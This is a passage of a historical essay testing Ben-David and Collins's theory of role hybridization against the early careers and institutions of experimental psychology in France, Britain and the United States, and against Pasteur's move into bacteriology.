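The separate chairs and the degree came from demand for psychologists outside the universities, a demand the theory does not cover. Competition for physiology chairs in the 1860s cannot explain why the German army wanted a professional examination in 1941. Ben-David and Collins also compared countries by where a lasting group of experimenters first appeared. If they had compared them by separate departments, Germany would have come after the United States, where psychologists had their own departments much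 earlier.

They could fairly reply that they never promised separate departments. They wrote about a new scientific role and steady growth in research, and Germany had both before 1914. Ash's objection is stronger against their claim that people had found a new occupation. In 1913 an experimental psychologist could make a career in Germany, but the senior post he hoped for was a chair of philosophy, so he had good reason not to insist that psychology was a separate science.

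## Why did experimental psychology develop differently in France and Britain?

In Germany an experimenter could hold a philosophy chair and train others who might win chairs themselves. France and Britain also had philosophers, physiologists and a strong interest in the mind, but neither produced its own lasting school of experimenters in those decades. Ben-David and Collins looked for the reason in how people made their careers.

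They explain the French case by prestige. A French thinker's standing came more from his own brilliance than from his discipline, so a physiologist who took up philosophical questions had no higher-ranked identity to defend. Academic posts were also not strictly tied to disciplines. The anthropologist Lucien Lévy-Bruhl held a chair of philosophy, and the sociologist Émile Durkheim one of education. The Collège de France in Paris, the country's most prestigious institution, could create a chair for an outstanding individual, but it expected him to do research and gave him no pupils to train. Getting such a chair also depended on luck. Henri Piéron got his, in the physiology of sensation, only because the professor of archaeology had died without a suitable successor.

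In Britain, a thinker or scientist could win respect without a university post. England had only two universities before 1832, and Ben-David and Collins describe them as places where upper-class intellectuals passed the time. Herbert Spencer and John Stuart Mill never held academic posts, and doctors did most physiological research in independent hospitals. British physiologists therefore had less reason to seek chairs in philosophy.

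### Was philosophy easier to enter there too?

Ben-David and Collins counted posts in both countries from 1892 on, using a university directory. The Russian translation gives the chairs and the total number of posts, so one can work out the number of juniors per chair, as for Germany:

| Country and year | Philosophy: chairs | Philosophy: juniors | Juniors per chair | Physiology: chairs | Physiology: juniors | Juniors per chair |
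|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France 1892 | 17 | 10 | 0.59 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 |
| France 1900 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 12 | 8 | 0.67 |
| France 1910 | 22 | 8 | 0.36 | 14 | 13 | 0.93 |
| Britain 1892 | 13 | 2 | 0.15 | 9 | 11 | 1.22 |
| Britain 1900 | 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 12 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Britain 1910 | 19 | 19 | 1.00 | 14 | 15 | 1.07 |

Philosophy had fewer juniors per chair than physiology in both France and Britain in all three years, so by this measure it was easier to enter. In 1890 Germany had 0.75 juniors per chair in philosophy and 0.65 in physiology, making it the only one of the three countries where philosophy was the more crowded field around that time.

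These figures need some caution because they start eighteen years after Wundt moved to Zurich and the numbers are tiny. The count of two junior philosophers in all of Britain is hard to believe, and the directory may have missed college tutors at Oxford and Cambridge. Ben-David and Collins also argued that French physiology was still spreading from one university to the next, while German physiology had filled its chairs decades earlier. The table supports this, since France gained four chairs of physiology between 1892 and 1910 and Germany gained one between 1890 and 1910. But they also wrote that French physiologists were in a difficult position because they had fewer than one chair per university, which seems more like a reason to leave the field.

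On these figures, better career chances in philosophy cannot explain why Germany differed from France and Britain. The explanation for those two countries has to rest on the prestige of individuals and the opportunities for amateurs, and Ben-David and Collins had no figures for either.

### Four careers in Paris

Théodule Ribot did more than anyone to bring the new psychology to France. He had trained as a philosopher, founded the journal *Revue philosophique* in 1876 and wrote books on British and German psychology. In 1888 the Collège de France gave him a new chair of experimental and comparative psychology. But Ribot was not an experimenter, and when the Sorbonne got a psychology laboratory in 1889, he said he was not competent to run it.

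In *Psychologies expérimentales*, Carroy and Schmidgen (2002) compare this laboratory with Wundt's. Louis Liard, the official in charge of higher education, set up the French laboratory in 1889 to accompany Ribot's teaching. Its first director, Henri Beaunis, was a physiologist who had turned to psychology, so by training he was the closest French counterpart to Wundt. But he had already retired from physiology, so he was not trying to get around a blocked career.

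The Sorbonne laboratory owned the same kind of chronoscope as Leipzig and several devices of Wundt's design, but it had four rooms, while Leipzig had eleven by 1893. Its greatest handicap was that its directors could not award degrees, because it belonged to the École pratique des hautes études rather than the university. Carson (2011), in *Has psychology "found its true path"?*, describes the École as a loose collection of poorly funded research institutes with much less influence than the university or the Collège de France. Alfred Binet, who took over from Beaunis in 1894, complained in a letter the next year that foreigners wanted degrees and so went to German laboratories instead.

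Binet's career is the best test of the 1966 account. Ben-David and Collins thought he could move between law, entomology, psychiatry, experimental psychology and educational testing because French institutions would accommodate whatever he needed. Yet when Ribot's chair at the Collège de France fell vacant, Binet narrowly lost it to Pierre Janet. He then sought Janet's old post at the Sorbonne, which went to Georges Dumas. Binet was free to study what he liked, but he never got a chair. Even if boundaries between disciplines were weak in France, as they may have been, scholars still had to compete hard for the few good posts.

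Janet moved from philosophy into medicine, the reverse of Wundt's route. According to Carroy and Schmidgen, he was a young philosophy teacher without a medical degree when the neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot put him in charge of a psychological laboratory at the Salpêtrière hospital in Paris in 1890. In the Russian translation, Ben-David and Collins instead describe him as a psychiatrist from the start. If Janet changed fields for status or opportunity, he found it in medicine.

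Benjamin Bourdon, who does not appear on the 1966 list of French psychologists, had the French career most like a German one. He had worked in Wundt's laboratory, became professor of philosophy at Rennes and opened a laboratory there in 1896. He therefore combined a philosophy chair with an experimental programme, the combination that defined the new role in Germany. But he spent his teaching preparing students for the state examination for philosophy teachers, and he measured reaction times largely by himself, on himself. In 1913–14 an administrator wrote that he was better appreciated abroad than in France. The role was thus possible in France without large numbers of physiologists seeking philosophy chairs, but Bourdon lacked students who could expect to make a living from experimental psychology.

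In 1903 the psychologist Nicolas Vaschide counted one chair of experimental psychology at the Sorbonne and one at the Collège de France. Carson adds that people trained in psychology who wanted to teach in secondary schools had to compete with philosophy graduates, because psychology was part of the philosophy course. Several other psychologists worked in asylums or lived on small grants.

### Illness and hypnosis as experiments

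So far this section has followed Ben-David and Collins in looking for people like Wundt. But French writers used "experimental psychology" in a wider sense. Carroy and Schmidgen, drawing on earlier studies by Carroy and Régine Plas, distinguish three meanings: any psychology free of metaphysics, laboratory work in Wundt's manner, and experiments that used illness and hypnosis. Carroy and Plas regard the last as a French tradition in its own right.

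The physiologist Claude Bernard had taught that a disease is an experiment performed by nature. If a patient forgets last week but remembers his childhood, for example, the illness has separated two kinds of memory that a healthy mind keeps together, and a psychologist can learn from this. Ribot applied this idea in three very successful books on diseases of memory, will and personality, published between 1881 and 1885.

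Hypnosis let researchers produce such changes on purpose. An experimenter could put someone into a trance, suggest that her arm was numb, and observe what she felt and did. In 1885 Beaunis published an article on hypnosis as an experimental method in psychology. That year Charcot became president of a new Society of Physiological Psychology, which organized the first international congress of psychology in Paris in 1889. Much of the research presented there was on hypnosis and mental illness.

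Wundt attacked this work in 1892. He denied that suggestion was an experimental procedure, and he compared hypnotism and spiritualism to the centre left and far left of one political movement. He was partly defending his own meaning of "experimental psychology", but he also had a point. Charcot's patients at the Salpêtrière showed striking and regular symptoms under hypnosis, and a rival school at Nancy, to which Beaunis belonged, held that the hypnotists had produced these symptoms by suggestion. Binet had defended Charcot, but in the 1890s he came to accept that suggestion had shaped those results. Expectations may also have influenced some of the Leipzig results.

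Binet's later experiments combined the two traditions. At Leipzig, the observer often sat in a separate room to avoid distractions. Binet stayed in the room, called out "attention!" before each trial and asked people what they had noticed. He thought that allowing people only to react reduced them to automatons. He also doubted that the results of timing mental acts were worth the enormous labour. In work published in 1903, he asked people who had judged two pressures equal to describe what they had felt. According to Carson, they described very different experiences and did not all mean the same thing by "equal". These differences are a problem for Fechner's scale of sensation, which relies on such judgments.

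Binet then did most of his research outside the Sorbonne laboratory, studying his two daughters, Paris schoolchildren, chess players and people who could do very large sums in their heads. Piéron, his successor, later said that Binet had neglected the laboratory. Piéron had an interest in claiming to have revived it, but the laboratory did not grow under Binet, while Wundt kept adding rooms to his.

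### Does the definition decide the result?

Ben-David and Collins left psychiatrists out because they saw medicine as a profession with its own ideas, independent of philosophy. They applied this rule to every country, but it affected France more because so much French psychology took place in hospitals. Janet had a laboratory at the Salpêtrière, Dumas opened one at the Sainte-Anne hospital in 1897, and the psychiatrist Édouard Toulouse opened one at the Villejuif asylum in 1899. Counting those at the Sorbonne and Rennes, three of these five laboratories were in hospitals or asylums. Toulouse and Vaschide, who published a manual of experimental psychology with Piéron in 1904, are missing from the list of French psychologists.

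The rule also assumes a clear border between psychology and medicine. *Psychology* (2003), a chapter in *The Cambridge History of Science*, describes psychologists' attempts to free themselves from philosophy and medicine as never completely successful. Not all French psychologists wanted to be free of medicine. In an introduction to the *Traité de psychologie*, which Dumas edited in 1923–24, the philosopher André Lalande called the study of mental illness the main source of progress in psychology and thought that psychophysics had achieved little so far. Someone who shared Lalande's view and counted only contributions to psychopathology would probably conclude that Germany had fallen behind.

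Tracing only teachers and pupils also misses some French influence. Narziß Ach and Karl Bühler, who worked with Külpe at Würzburg on experiments about thinking, both acknowledged a debt to Binet, though neither had been his pupil. Bühler credited him with being the first to describe thought without images. Binet noticed that people were calling this way of studying thought the Würzburg method, and in 1908 he suggested "method of Paris" as a fairer name.

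The objection has limits, though, because the 1966 argument depended on lines of pupils, and a longer list of French psychologists would not necessarily contain longer lines. Charcot's group came closest to having one, but it lost much of its authority when its experiments on hypnosis fell into doubt. The definition also cannot explain why French publications declined after 1900, since that count covered every kind of psychology. Ben-David and Collins were therefore probably right that French psychology had trouble producing new generations of psychologists, but wrong to present it as mostly isolated individuals who had not started anything.

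### What explains the French case?

Career structure best explains why French experimenters had so few successors. The main obstacle was that few posts allowed a psychologist to award degrees and place his students. Ben-David and Collins recognized part of this problem when they described the Collège de France. Career structure is a simpler explanation than role hybridization because it does not depend on whether physiologists looked down on philosophers.

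The intellectual tradition better explains what the French chose to study. Ribot and Binet knew the German methods and had access to the instruments, but they found it more rewarding to study illness, hypnosis and individual differences. French philosophers also gained a forceful argument against mental measurement in 1889, when Henri Bergson published a book describing mental life as a continuous flow that cannot be divided into units. Carroy and Schmidgen think that Bergson influenced Janet and Binet as well as philosophers, and probably helped to discredit in advance the timing of mental acts.

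Religion seems to have mattered less. Ribot wanted to replace the older French "science of the human soul" (his phrase, quoted in Hatfield's *Psychology Old and New*, 2001), yet a chair was created for him and a senior official set up a laboratory to accompany his lectures. The state therefore does not seem to have feared psychology on religious grounds.

Ben-David and Collins explained why the movement did not begin in France, but they admitted at the end of their paper that they had not explained why France, unlike Britain and the United States, failed to join it later as it grew. Part of the answer may be that France joined late. Piéron took over the Sorbonne laboratory after Binet's death and, between the two world wars, brought French experimental psychology into line with work abroad. But he did not get a professorship until 1923, and by then the First World War had killed many of the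 younger scholars who would have succeeded the older generation.

### British psychology outside the laboratory

In 1870 Ribot thought Britain led the field and credited its psychologists with opening a new epoch. Nine years later, as Hatfield notes, he credited the Germans with creating a "new psychology" and called British psychology descriptive. The British still had ideas, but they had not turned psychology into laboratory work.

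The British knew what the Germans were doing. The philosopher Alexander Bain founded the journal *Mind* in 1876, and roughly half its pages covered psychology. That January it published *Physiological Psychology in Germany*, which credited German physiologists since Johannes Müller with the strict research habits that a new science of the mind needed. British readers could therefore learn about the German work nearly four years before Wundt's students began their experiments at Leipzig. This supports Ben-David and Collins's claim that the ideas for a new science are usually available in several countries.

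Their description of British careers also holds up fairly well. Hatfield lists James Mill, John Stuart Mill, George Henry Lewes, Francis Galton and George Romanes as important writers on psychology who had no university appointments. Lewes and Spencer treated the mind as a way for an organism to adapt to its surroundings, and Romanes studied animals, all of which could be done at home.

Galton is Ben-David and Collins's main example of an amateur. He measured how people differ in their abilities and worked out statistical methods for comparing them, but he also studied geography, chemistry and photography. He left no school of psychologists, but he did have one in statistics, where Karl Pearson developed his methods and psychologists later borrowed from the field. Ben-David and Collins left out Pearson because he was a statistician, and Romanes and C. Lloyd Morgan, who both studied animal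 minds, because they were biologists.

*"Discipline History" and "Intellectual History"* discusses the difficulty of writing the history of the social sciences as a set of separate disciplines. A historian can instead study what people were doing at the time as part of a wider intellectual life. From that point of view, Galton did not fail to found psychology, because he never set out to. Ben-David and Collins could accept this, since they counted his work as idea hybridization.

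### The will and the soul

Many British readers also had a moral objection to explaining the mind through physiology. If every decision results from events in the nerves, it is hard to see how anyone is free to choose or deserves blame. The psychiatrist Henry Maudsley accepted the physiological view and wanted to replace the will as a mental entity with "a confederation of nerve-centres", a phrase quoted in *Physiology and Mind in the 1870s*. The physiologist William Carpenter did not accept this view. He argued in *Principles of Mental Physiology* (1874) that much mental activity is automatic and unconscious, but also that people are directly aware of a power to determine their own actions, and that this awareness is enough to refute materialism.

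The historian Lorraine Daston studied British responses to physiological psychology (Daston, 1978) and returned to the subject of the will in a 1982 essay. The will caused trouble even for Carpenter, an expert on the nervous system. He thought physiology could explain much of mental life, but not the will.

This resistance can explain why some people disliked physiological psychology, but not fully why laboratories were lacking. Wundt also rejected materialism and gave the will a central place in his psychology. A physiological view of the mind did not lead straight to a laboratory either. Jacyna's *The physiology of mind, the unity of nature and the moral order* attributes to Wundt, Spencer and Bain the same basic doctrine that the mind depends on the material conditions from which it arises, but only Wundt founded a school of experimenters on it.

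British philosophers had their own intellectual reasons for avoiding laboratory work. James Ward, whose 1886 article in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* was widely read, took individual consciousness as the subject of psychology. He doubted that physiologists yet knew enough about the brain to help. His student G. F. Stout likewise emphasized the unity and purpose of mental life, and neither man needed laboratory instruments to make his arguments.

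But Ward was open to experiments, and in 1877 he and the logician John Venn proposed a psychophysics laboratory at Cambridge. By the usual account, the university turned them down because putting the human soul on a pair of scales would insult religion. If this is accurate, it is the clearest case in either country of religion keeping experimental psychology out of a university.

The episode also counts against the claim that British thinkers had little reason to create a new academic role. Ward and Venn wanted to bring experimental psychology into a university two years before Wundt's laboratory opened, and neither was a physiologist trying to leave a crowded field. But they lacked permission, and Wundt had been able to start without it.

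According to Hatfield, Cambridge got a psychology laboratory in the mid-1890s and University College London got one in 1897. In 1901 psychologists founded the society that became the British Psychological Society. By then, researchers could get laboratory training in Germany. W. H. R. Rivers, who taught at Cambridge, had studied with the physiologist Ewald Hering. Ben-David and Collins did not count Rivers as an independent innovator because nobody could study in Germany in the 1890s without hearing about the new psychology. Cambridge created a chair of experimental psychology in 1931, and Oxford had no chair of psychology until 1947.

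Career structure still explains the British case better than religion or intellectual tradition does, because Britain had few universities and most of them did not yet focus mainly on research. Religious opposition probably delayed the Cambridge laboratory by fifteen years or more, but it cannot explain why no other university built one first. Ben-David and Collins's specific claim that British physiologists stayed out of philosophy because they could make a reputation elsewhere is less well supported. They did not name any such physiologist, and their figures for 1892 suggest that anyone who wanted to move would have found few juniors ahead of him.

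## Why did psychology separate from philosophy earlier in American universities?

In the mid-1890s, when Cambridge got its first psychology laboratory, the United States already had about thirty. American psychologists also had a national association and two rival journals. Yet before 1880 the country had contributed very little to the new psychology, and few of its colleges did research in any subject.

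### Mental philosophy in the colleges

Ben-David and Collins describe American colleges before the 1870s as too small for anyone to specialize. The country had 182 colleges in 1861, with six teachers each on average. Students learned by memorizing, and pay was so low that teaching was mainly a way for needy clergymen to add to their income. Psychology was part of philosophy, which the college president taught himself, and about 90 per cent of presidents were clergymen. Raphelson (1968) reports that the first two men to teach "mental philosophy", as people then called it, at the University of Michigan were both presidents of the university.

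Most colleges taught the Common Sense philosophy of Thomas Reid, Dugald Stewart and other Scots. It held that people can trust their natural powers of knowing and judging, including a God-given moral sense. The usual curriculum, which *Philosophy in 19th C* (2025) traces to the Scottish minister John Witherspoon, led up to a course in moral philosophy. This pattern lasted at least until the Civil War, and much longer in some places.

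G. Stanley Hall, who had studied under this system, described it in *Mind* in 1879, and Green (2000) quotes his figures in *Institutions of Early Experimental Psychology*. Hall counted nearly 300 non-Catholic colleges, more than 200 of them strictly denominational, and thought that fewer than half a dozen colleges or universities taught metaphysics without reference to theology. Many philosophy teachers had trained only in theological seminaries. Hall did not yet have a permanent university post, so he had an interest in showing that the existing teachers were inadequate, but the number of clergymen among college presidents supports his account.

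When experimental psychologists began to look for posts in America, they met fewer specialists with an established claim to the subject than in Germany. Germany had several dozen philosophy professors with careers in the field to defend. American university presidents who taught philosophy alongside their other duties had no such careers.

### Departments with room for another professor

Johns Hopkins University opened in Baltimore in 1876, mainly to train students who already had a bachelor's degree. Older universities soon set up graduate schools too. In *The Marketplace of Ideas*, Louis Menand dates many familiar features of American higher education to this period, including the expectation that professors should have doctorates and publish research, the national professional association, and the modern academic department. Menand cites the historian Walter Metzger, who found that nearly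 every subject acquired new organizations of this kind between 1870 and 1900. Psychologists who formed their own organizations were therefore doing what scholars in many other subjects did, and most of those scholars had no quarrel with philosophers.

The department system was probably the main reason psychology separated from philosophy earlier in American universities. A German university had about two chairs of philosophy, so an experimenter who got one kept a philosopher out of it. An American department could have several professors, so a university that wanted an experimental psychologist could add one and keep its philosophers.

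Columbia separated psychology from philosophy in stages. Columbia University's *A Brief History* describes an 1877 course, "The Principles of Philosophy and Psychology", in a department that also taught English literature. The English teachers got a separate department in 1881, which left philosophy, ethics and psychology together. In 1892 the university created a professorship of psychology for James McKeen Cattell, Wundt's former assistant. Wikipedia's *James McKeen Cattell* gives 1891 for his move to Columbia and describes him as head of a department of psychology, anthropology and philosophy. Cattell was thus a professor of psychology before psychology had its own department. Most leading German psychologists were still professors of philosophy forty years later.

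Universities also competed for such people. Cattell had come to Columbia from Pennsylvania, Frank Angell moved from Cornell to Stanford, and James Mark Baldwin moved from Toronto to Princeton. Each opened a laboratory at both of his universities, and the first university then needed to replace him. In 1892 Harvard brought Hugo Münsterberg from Germany, and Cornell brought Edward Titchener, an Englishman with a Leipzig doctorate, to take over from Angell.

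### Forty-three laboratories

Nobody had compiled a full list of American laboratories with their founding dates when Garvey (1929), in *List of American Psychology Laboratories*, set out to make one. He sent a questionnaire to about 200 institutions, received replies from about 65 per cent of them, and filled some gaps from other sources. His list includes 43 laboratories dated to 1900 or earlier:

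| Years | New laboratories | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1887 | 3 | 3 |
| 1888–1890 | 9 | 12 |
| 1891–1893 | 13 | 25 |
| 1894–1896 | 7 | 32 |
| 1897–1900 | 11 | 43 |

The total includes Toronto and Buenos Aires, so it overstates the number in the United States by two. It also counts laboratories that were founded, whether or not they were still operating. For example, Johns Hopkins closed its laboratory in 1887 and did not reopen it until 1903.

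Some of these laboratories can't have been much more than a room with a few instruments. Wisconsin began with a grant of $500 in 1888, Iowa with $175 in 1890 and Wyoming with about $50 in 1900. Greenwood (2015) writes in *Psychology in America* that by 1892 America had more and better laboratories than Germany. It is plausible that America had more, but doubtful that they were better, because half of the eighteen universities he names had only facilities for teaching and demonstration. He also includes Johns Hopkins in the other half, although its laboratory was closed.

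At least thirteen of the 43 had a first director who had studied with Wundt. The directors were Hall at Johns Hopkins, Cattell at Pennsylvania and Columbia, Harry Wolfe at Nebraska, Baldwin at Toronto and Princeton, Angell at Cornell and Stanford, Edward Pace at the Catholic University, Edward Scripture at Yale, George Stratton at California, Walter Dill Scott at Northwestern and Charles Judd at New York University. The thirteen include many of the universities that went on to train researchers, so Leipzig's presence was stronger than the proportion suggests.

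Hall soon gave Americans a way to train at home. He had a divinity degree and a Harvard doctorate, and he had worked at Leipzig just as Wundt's laboratory was starting. Accounts differ on when he opened his laboratory at Johns Hopkins. Ben-David and Collins give 1881, while Garvey gives 1883–84, and eCampusOntario's *History of Psychology* also puts the first American laboratory four years after Wundt's. The difference may depend on whether one counts Hall's first experiments or his first dedicated rooms. His pupils became the first laboratory directors at Wisconsin, Clark, Iowa and Bryn Mawr, so an American student could now learn to experiment and find a post where he could continue without leaving the country.

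In 1887 Hall founded the *American Journal of Psychology* for scientific rather than speculative work, but he had trouble filling it. Green reports that the only substantial article in the fourth issue was more than 130 pages on the ancient Greek philosopher Heraclitus. This supports Ben-David and Collins's claim that a new professional identity can come before a rise in output, since Hall founded the journal before he had enough experiments to fill it.

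Hall filled much of the journal with work from his own university and largely shut out Cattell and Baldwin. They asked him either to accept a board of editors or to sell them the journal. When he refused, they founded the *Psychological Review* in 1894. Four years earlier, Ebbinghaus had similarly helped start a German journal because Wundt's journal published little except work from Leipzig.

### William James as a test case

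William James had the American career most like Wundt's. He trained in medicine, taught physiology at Harvard and then moved into philosophy. His *Principles of Psychology* (1890) was one of only two major English-language textbooks on the new psychology when the psychologists founded their association. Ben-David and Collins report that he set up a small demonstration laboratory at Harvard in 1875 and later claimed it was the world's first psychological laboratory. He became professor of philosophy in 1885, professor of psychology in 1889 and professor of philosophy again in 1897.

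Ben-David and Collins nevertheless count him only as a maker of hybrid ideas, partly because he came to prefer the role of philosopher. They argue that he mostly presented European ideas and discoveries, and that he became seriously interested in philosophy just as experimental psychology was taking off in America. All his main philosophical works appeared after 1897.

James looks like a founder by Ben-David and Collins's own definition. They describe him as the only American on their list who had not learned from earlier psychologists, and he had pupils who became psychologists. Hall completed his Harvard doctorate under him in 1878, and Mary Whiton Calkins, Edward Thorndike and James Angell, who are also on the list, studied with him later. His return to philosophy is a poor reason to exclude him. Wundt also wrote long works of philosophy and held a chair of philosophy until he retired,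 while James held the title of professor of psychology for eight years.

A better reason to leave James out is that he did little to train experimenters. Münsterberg took over the laboratory in 1892. Thorndike finished his doctorate with Cattell at Columbia, and Hall went on to Germany. James got gifted people interested in the mind, but they learned much of their experimental work from others. Without the German laboratories, his pupils might have become philosophers or physicians with an interest in psychology.

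James is a difficult case for the theory of role hybridization, whether or not he is counted as having created a new role. He moved from physiology to philosophy, but there is little sign that a shortage of posts forced him out, since Harvard had hired him to teach physiology. Ben-David and Collins write that philosophy dominated American colleges as it had dominated German universities at the start of the century, so it did not have the low academic standing that their third condition requires. If James created a new role, he did so with two of the three conditions unmet. If he did not, his case fits their view that a scientist under no pressure has less reason to create one. But a single professor who disliked laboratory work is weak evidence for that view, because his tastes could explain the result equally well.

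### Moving the philosophers out

Early in 1892 Hall, by then president of Clark University, invited people interested in psychology to form an association. Green (2001) points out in a later part of *Institutions of Early Experimental Psychology* that physiologists and other specialists were already founding such societies. A small group met at Clark on 8 July and elected 31 members of the American Psychological Association.

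Fernberger (1932), in *The American Psychological Association*, described these 31 members as a mixture of psychologists, educators, philosophers and physicians. They included the philosophers John Dewey and Josiah Royce. He doubted that more than 20 would have qualified for full membership by the standards of his own day.

Members soon seem to have complained that philosophers were giving too many of the papers. In 1895 they discussed a separate philosophical society, or a philosophical section within the Association. The next year Lightner Witmer, another of Wundt's former students, proposed that the Council draw up a plan for an "American Philosophical or Metaphysical Association". Fernberger thought this would have removed the philosophers from the Association entirely. The Council apparently did little, and in 1898 Edmund Sanford, who ran the laboratory at Clark, raised the idea of a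 philosophical section again.

Philosophers in the Midwest then formed the Western Philosophical Association in 1900, and others founded the American Philosophical Association in 1901. In 1906 the Council of the American Psychological Association announced that people with posts in related subjects, such as philosophy or education, would no longer qualify for membership unless they had also done research. Fernberger explains that the psychologists' association had more than 200 members by then and no longer needed people who took up psychology as a sideline. Titchener had already started a separate group for experimentalists in 1904 because he found the association too broad.

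Many philosophers had not wanted to lose psychology, and Green explains why those in the British tradition were especially reluctant. John Locke, David Hume and John Stuart Mill had used their theories of perception and association to work out how people should inquire into anything, including nature. Separating psychology from philosophy therefore seemed to imply that philosophers were not qualified to examine their own methods. Most people also regarded logic as the study of right thinking, which gave American philosophers who agreed a good reason to keep psychology. Husserl and the neo-Kantians had argued that logic did not depend on psychology, so they could let it go more easily.

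Philosophy journals were still full of psychology in the 1890s. The first issue of the *Philosophical Review* had a thirty-page review of James's *Principles*. *How the launch of a new journal in 1904 may have changed* (2017) examines the *Philosophical Review*, *The Monist* and the *Journal of Philosophy, Psychology, and Scientific Methods*, which began in 1904, over the period from 1890 to 1913. The two older journals published a great deal of psychology until 1903 and very little after the third appeared. The new journal attracted newer kinds of philosophical psychology while interest in the traditional kinds disappeared, so the material did not simply move from one place to another. Philosophers and psychologists already had separate associations by then, so the journal may have benefited from the separation as much as it caused it.

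### How many separate departments?

In 1904 James Burt Miner published a survey of how American universities were treating psychology. Greenwood draws on it and on later work by the historian Thomas Camfield for the state of the field that year:

| Measure, 1904 | Number |
|---|---|
| Psychology laboratories | 49 |
| Members of the American Psychological Association | 169 |
| Institutions with three or more psychology courses | 62 |

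Psychology also ranked fourth among the sciences in the number of doctorates awarded. These figures show how quickly the subject had grown, but not how many universities had separated it from philosophy, since a philosophy department could own a laboratory, teach three courses in psychology and award doctorates for experimental work.

Some universities separated psychology from philosophy early. Clark had a psychology department when it opened in 1889, and Chicago separated the two subjects in about 1904. But Harvard, where James had set up his demonstration laboratory in 1875, kept them in one department until the 1930s. In 1905 its philosophers and psychological laboratory moved into the same new building, Emerson Hall.

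A lack of psychology cannot explain Harvard's delay, because the university had a famous psychologist, a well-equipped laboratory and an experimenter from Germany. Perhaps its psychologists had less reason to leave the philosophy department. James and Münsterberg both wrote philosophy, and in Germany Wundt and Stumpf, who used psychology to answer philosophical questions, had also opposed a separation. This explanation is weaker for the years after 1916, when James and Münsterberg were both dead but the department was still joint.

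Small institutions often could not afford two departments. James Millikin University told Garvey in the late 1920s that one man taught both philosophy and psychology and had no time for a laboratory. At the University of Manitoba in Canada, the head of the joint department explained that the laboratory would serve only undergraduates until the university appointed "a real psychologist instead of a 'philosopher'". American psychologists became a separate profession from philosophers around 1900, but their departments split one at a time over several decades.

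### Why it happened earlier

The strongest explanation is that American universities could add new subjects easily. Sociology had a similar history, although it did not grow out of a meeting between physiology and philosophy. Greenwood reports that by 1910 America had about fifty full-time professors of sociology, and about 400 colleges taught the subject. France still had only three chairs of sociology in 1930. Since sociology also spread quickly in America, the cause was probably the universities rather than psychology itself or its relations with philosophy.

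Demand from schools also helped psychology separate from philosophy. According to the biographical note in Hall's *The Unity of Mental Science*, he was professor of psychology and education at both Johns Hopkins and Clark, and in 1891 he founded a second journal, devoted to educational psychology. A university that trained teachers had a practical reason to hire a psychologist like him.

But the same demand had the opposite effect in Germany, where future teachers had to learn psychology for their philosophy examination. This gave psychologists a reason to stay with the philosophers. American universities had no national ministry to decide where psychology belonged, so each could place it in philosophy, in education or in its own department. Demand from schools could create jobs for more psychologists without determining which department they joined. The demand was also not mainly for experiments.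 Garvey was struck by how many teacher-training schools had no laboratory in the 1920s.

University presidents and deans may have favoured psychology because it promised useful knowledge. The dates suggest that it had delivered little of this at first. Universities had already founded about thirty laboratories by 1896, when a committee under Cattell presented its tests of memory, hearing, reaction time and other abilities, and Witmer opened his psychological clinic at Pennsylvania. When the apparatus cost only a few hundred dollars, a president could fund a laboratory before psychology had proved useful. He may also have wanted one because rival universities had them.

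The philosophers' wish to form their own profession explains less of the separation. It helps account for the new associations of 1900 and 1901, but by then psychologists already had professorships, laboratories and journals. Psychology could therefore separate without the philosophers' departure, though that departure made the separation more complete.

The terms of the separation also differed from those that German philosophers proposed in 1913, which called for the state to create chairs for psychology and new philosophy chairs to replace those that experimenters held. American psychologists already had their own posts, and many worked in the same departments as philosophers who had kept theirs. Psychologists such as Witmer were the first Americans to press for a division, and they wanted to remove philosophers from an association, which would not have cost anyone a salary. German philosophers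 had much more reason to organize against experimenters than American philosophers did, because they were competing with them for chairs.

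## Does role hybridization explain how other fields began?

Ben-David and Collins hoped for a theory that would predict where new sciences begin, but they examined only psychology in detail, with Germany as their one positive case. They also named bacteriology and psychoanalysis as products of role hybridization, but gave each only a sentence.

To test their general claim that newcomers from a more respected field make fundamental innovation more likely, one would have to look at many pairs of neighbouring fields, such as physics and biology in Britain in the 1950s. One would have to choose the pairs before finding out which had produced a new role.

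Suppose, with invented figures, that a historian examined 200 such pairs:

| | Pairs of fields | New roles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions present | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| At least one condition missing | 180 | 9 | 5% |

A new role would then be four times as likely where the conditions were present, but nine of the thirteen new roles would have begun where they were absent. So role hybridization could be a real mechanism and still explain only a minority of new fields. A historian who studied only the thirteen new roles would find four that fitted the theory, but could not tell whether the conditions had made any difference.

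The historian would also need separate measures of competition and standing from before anyone changed fields. It would be circular to infer philosophy's low standing from the fact that Wundt kept his laboratory methods, and then use that low standing to explain why he kept them.

Failures would be easy to find, because scholars often change fields without creating a new role. The encyclopedia entry *Sociology Among the Social Sciences* counts more than 200 recent European and American scholars who held joint appointments in sociology and political science or moved from one to the other. It also treats migration as only one of six ways social sciences have divided and recombined. Others include splitting a discipline in two and borrowing methods without changing fields. The entry traces sociology's own founders to several fields, including Émile Durkheim to philosophy, Max Weber to history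 and Vilfredo Pareto to economics, so a shortage of posts in any one field could hardly explain all three moves.

### Pasteur and bacteriology

According to Ben-David and Collins, Louis Pasteur moved from theoretical science to the practical problem of how wine ferments, tried to keep his theoretical outlook, and developed his discovery into a new specialty.

Pasteur's career was not blocked. He became a full professor of chemistry at Strasbourg before he was thirty, and in 1854 he became professor of chemistry and dean of the new science faculty at Lille. He already had a chair when he began his work on fermentation, and he did not give up chemistry to do it.

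Pasteur also probably did not feel that he had moved down. The biographical entry *Pasteur, Louis* describes his practical interests as growing to some extent naturally out of his basic research. He believed that each kind of fermentation had its own living microorganism, which gave producers an obvious reason to keep the wrong ones out. People had also long compared fermentation with disease, so the theory that microorganisms cause fermentation suggested that they cause disease too. Pasteur could therefore follow his own results from research on crystals to work on wine and then rabies.

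Geison argues in *Pasteur, Roux and rabies* that Pasteur always remained an experimental scientist. His main collaborator on rabies, Émile Roux, had trained as a physician and never entirely stopped thinking like one, and the two sometimes disagreed about how to approach the disease. This partly supports Ben-David and Collins, since Pasteur brought the outlook of his old field to a new subject. But Geison describes a conflict between two colleagues, while Ben-David and Collins needed a conflict within one man who had taken on a new role and could not give up the old one.

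Pasteur did not have much of an established field to enter, either. In *Outsiders as Innovators in the Life Sciences*, an introduction written with Oren Harman, Dietrich (2006) places him among the "outsiders before the inside", who worked on living things before biology was a clearly defined discipline. A field without settled posts or boundaries can't easily have a lower academic standing than chemistry.

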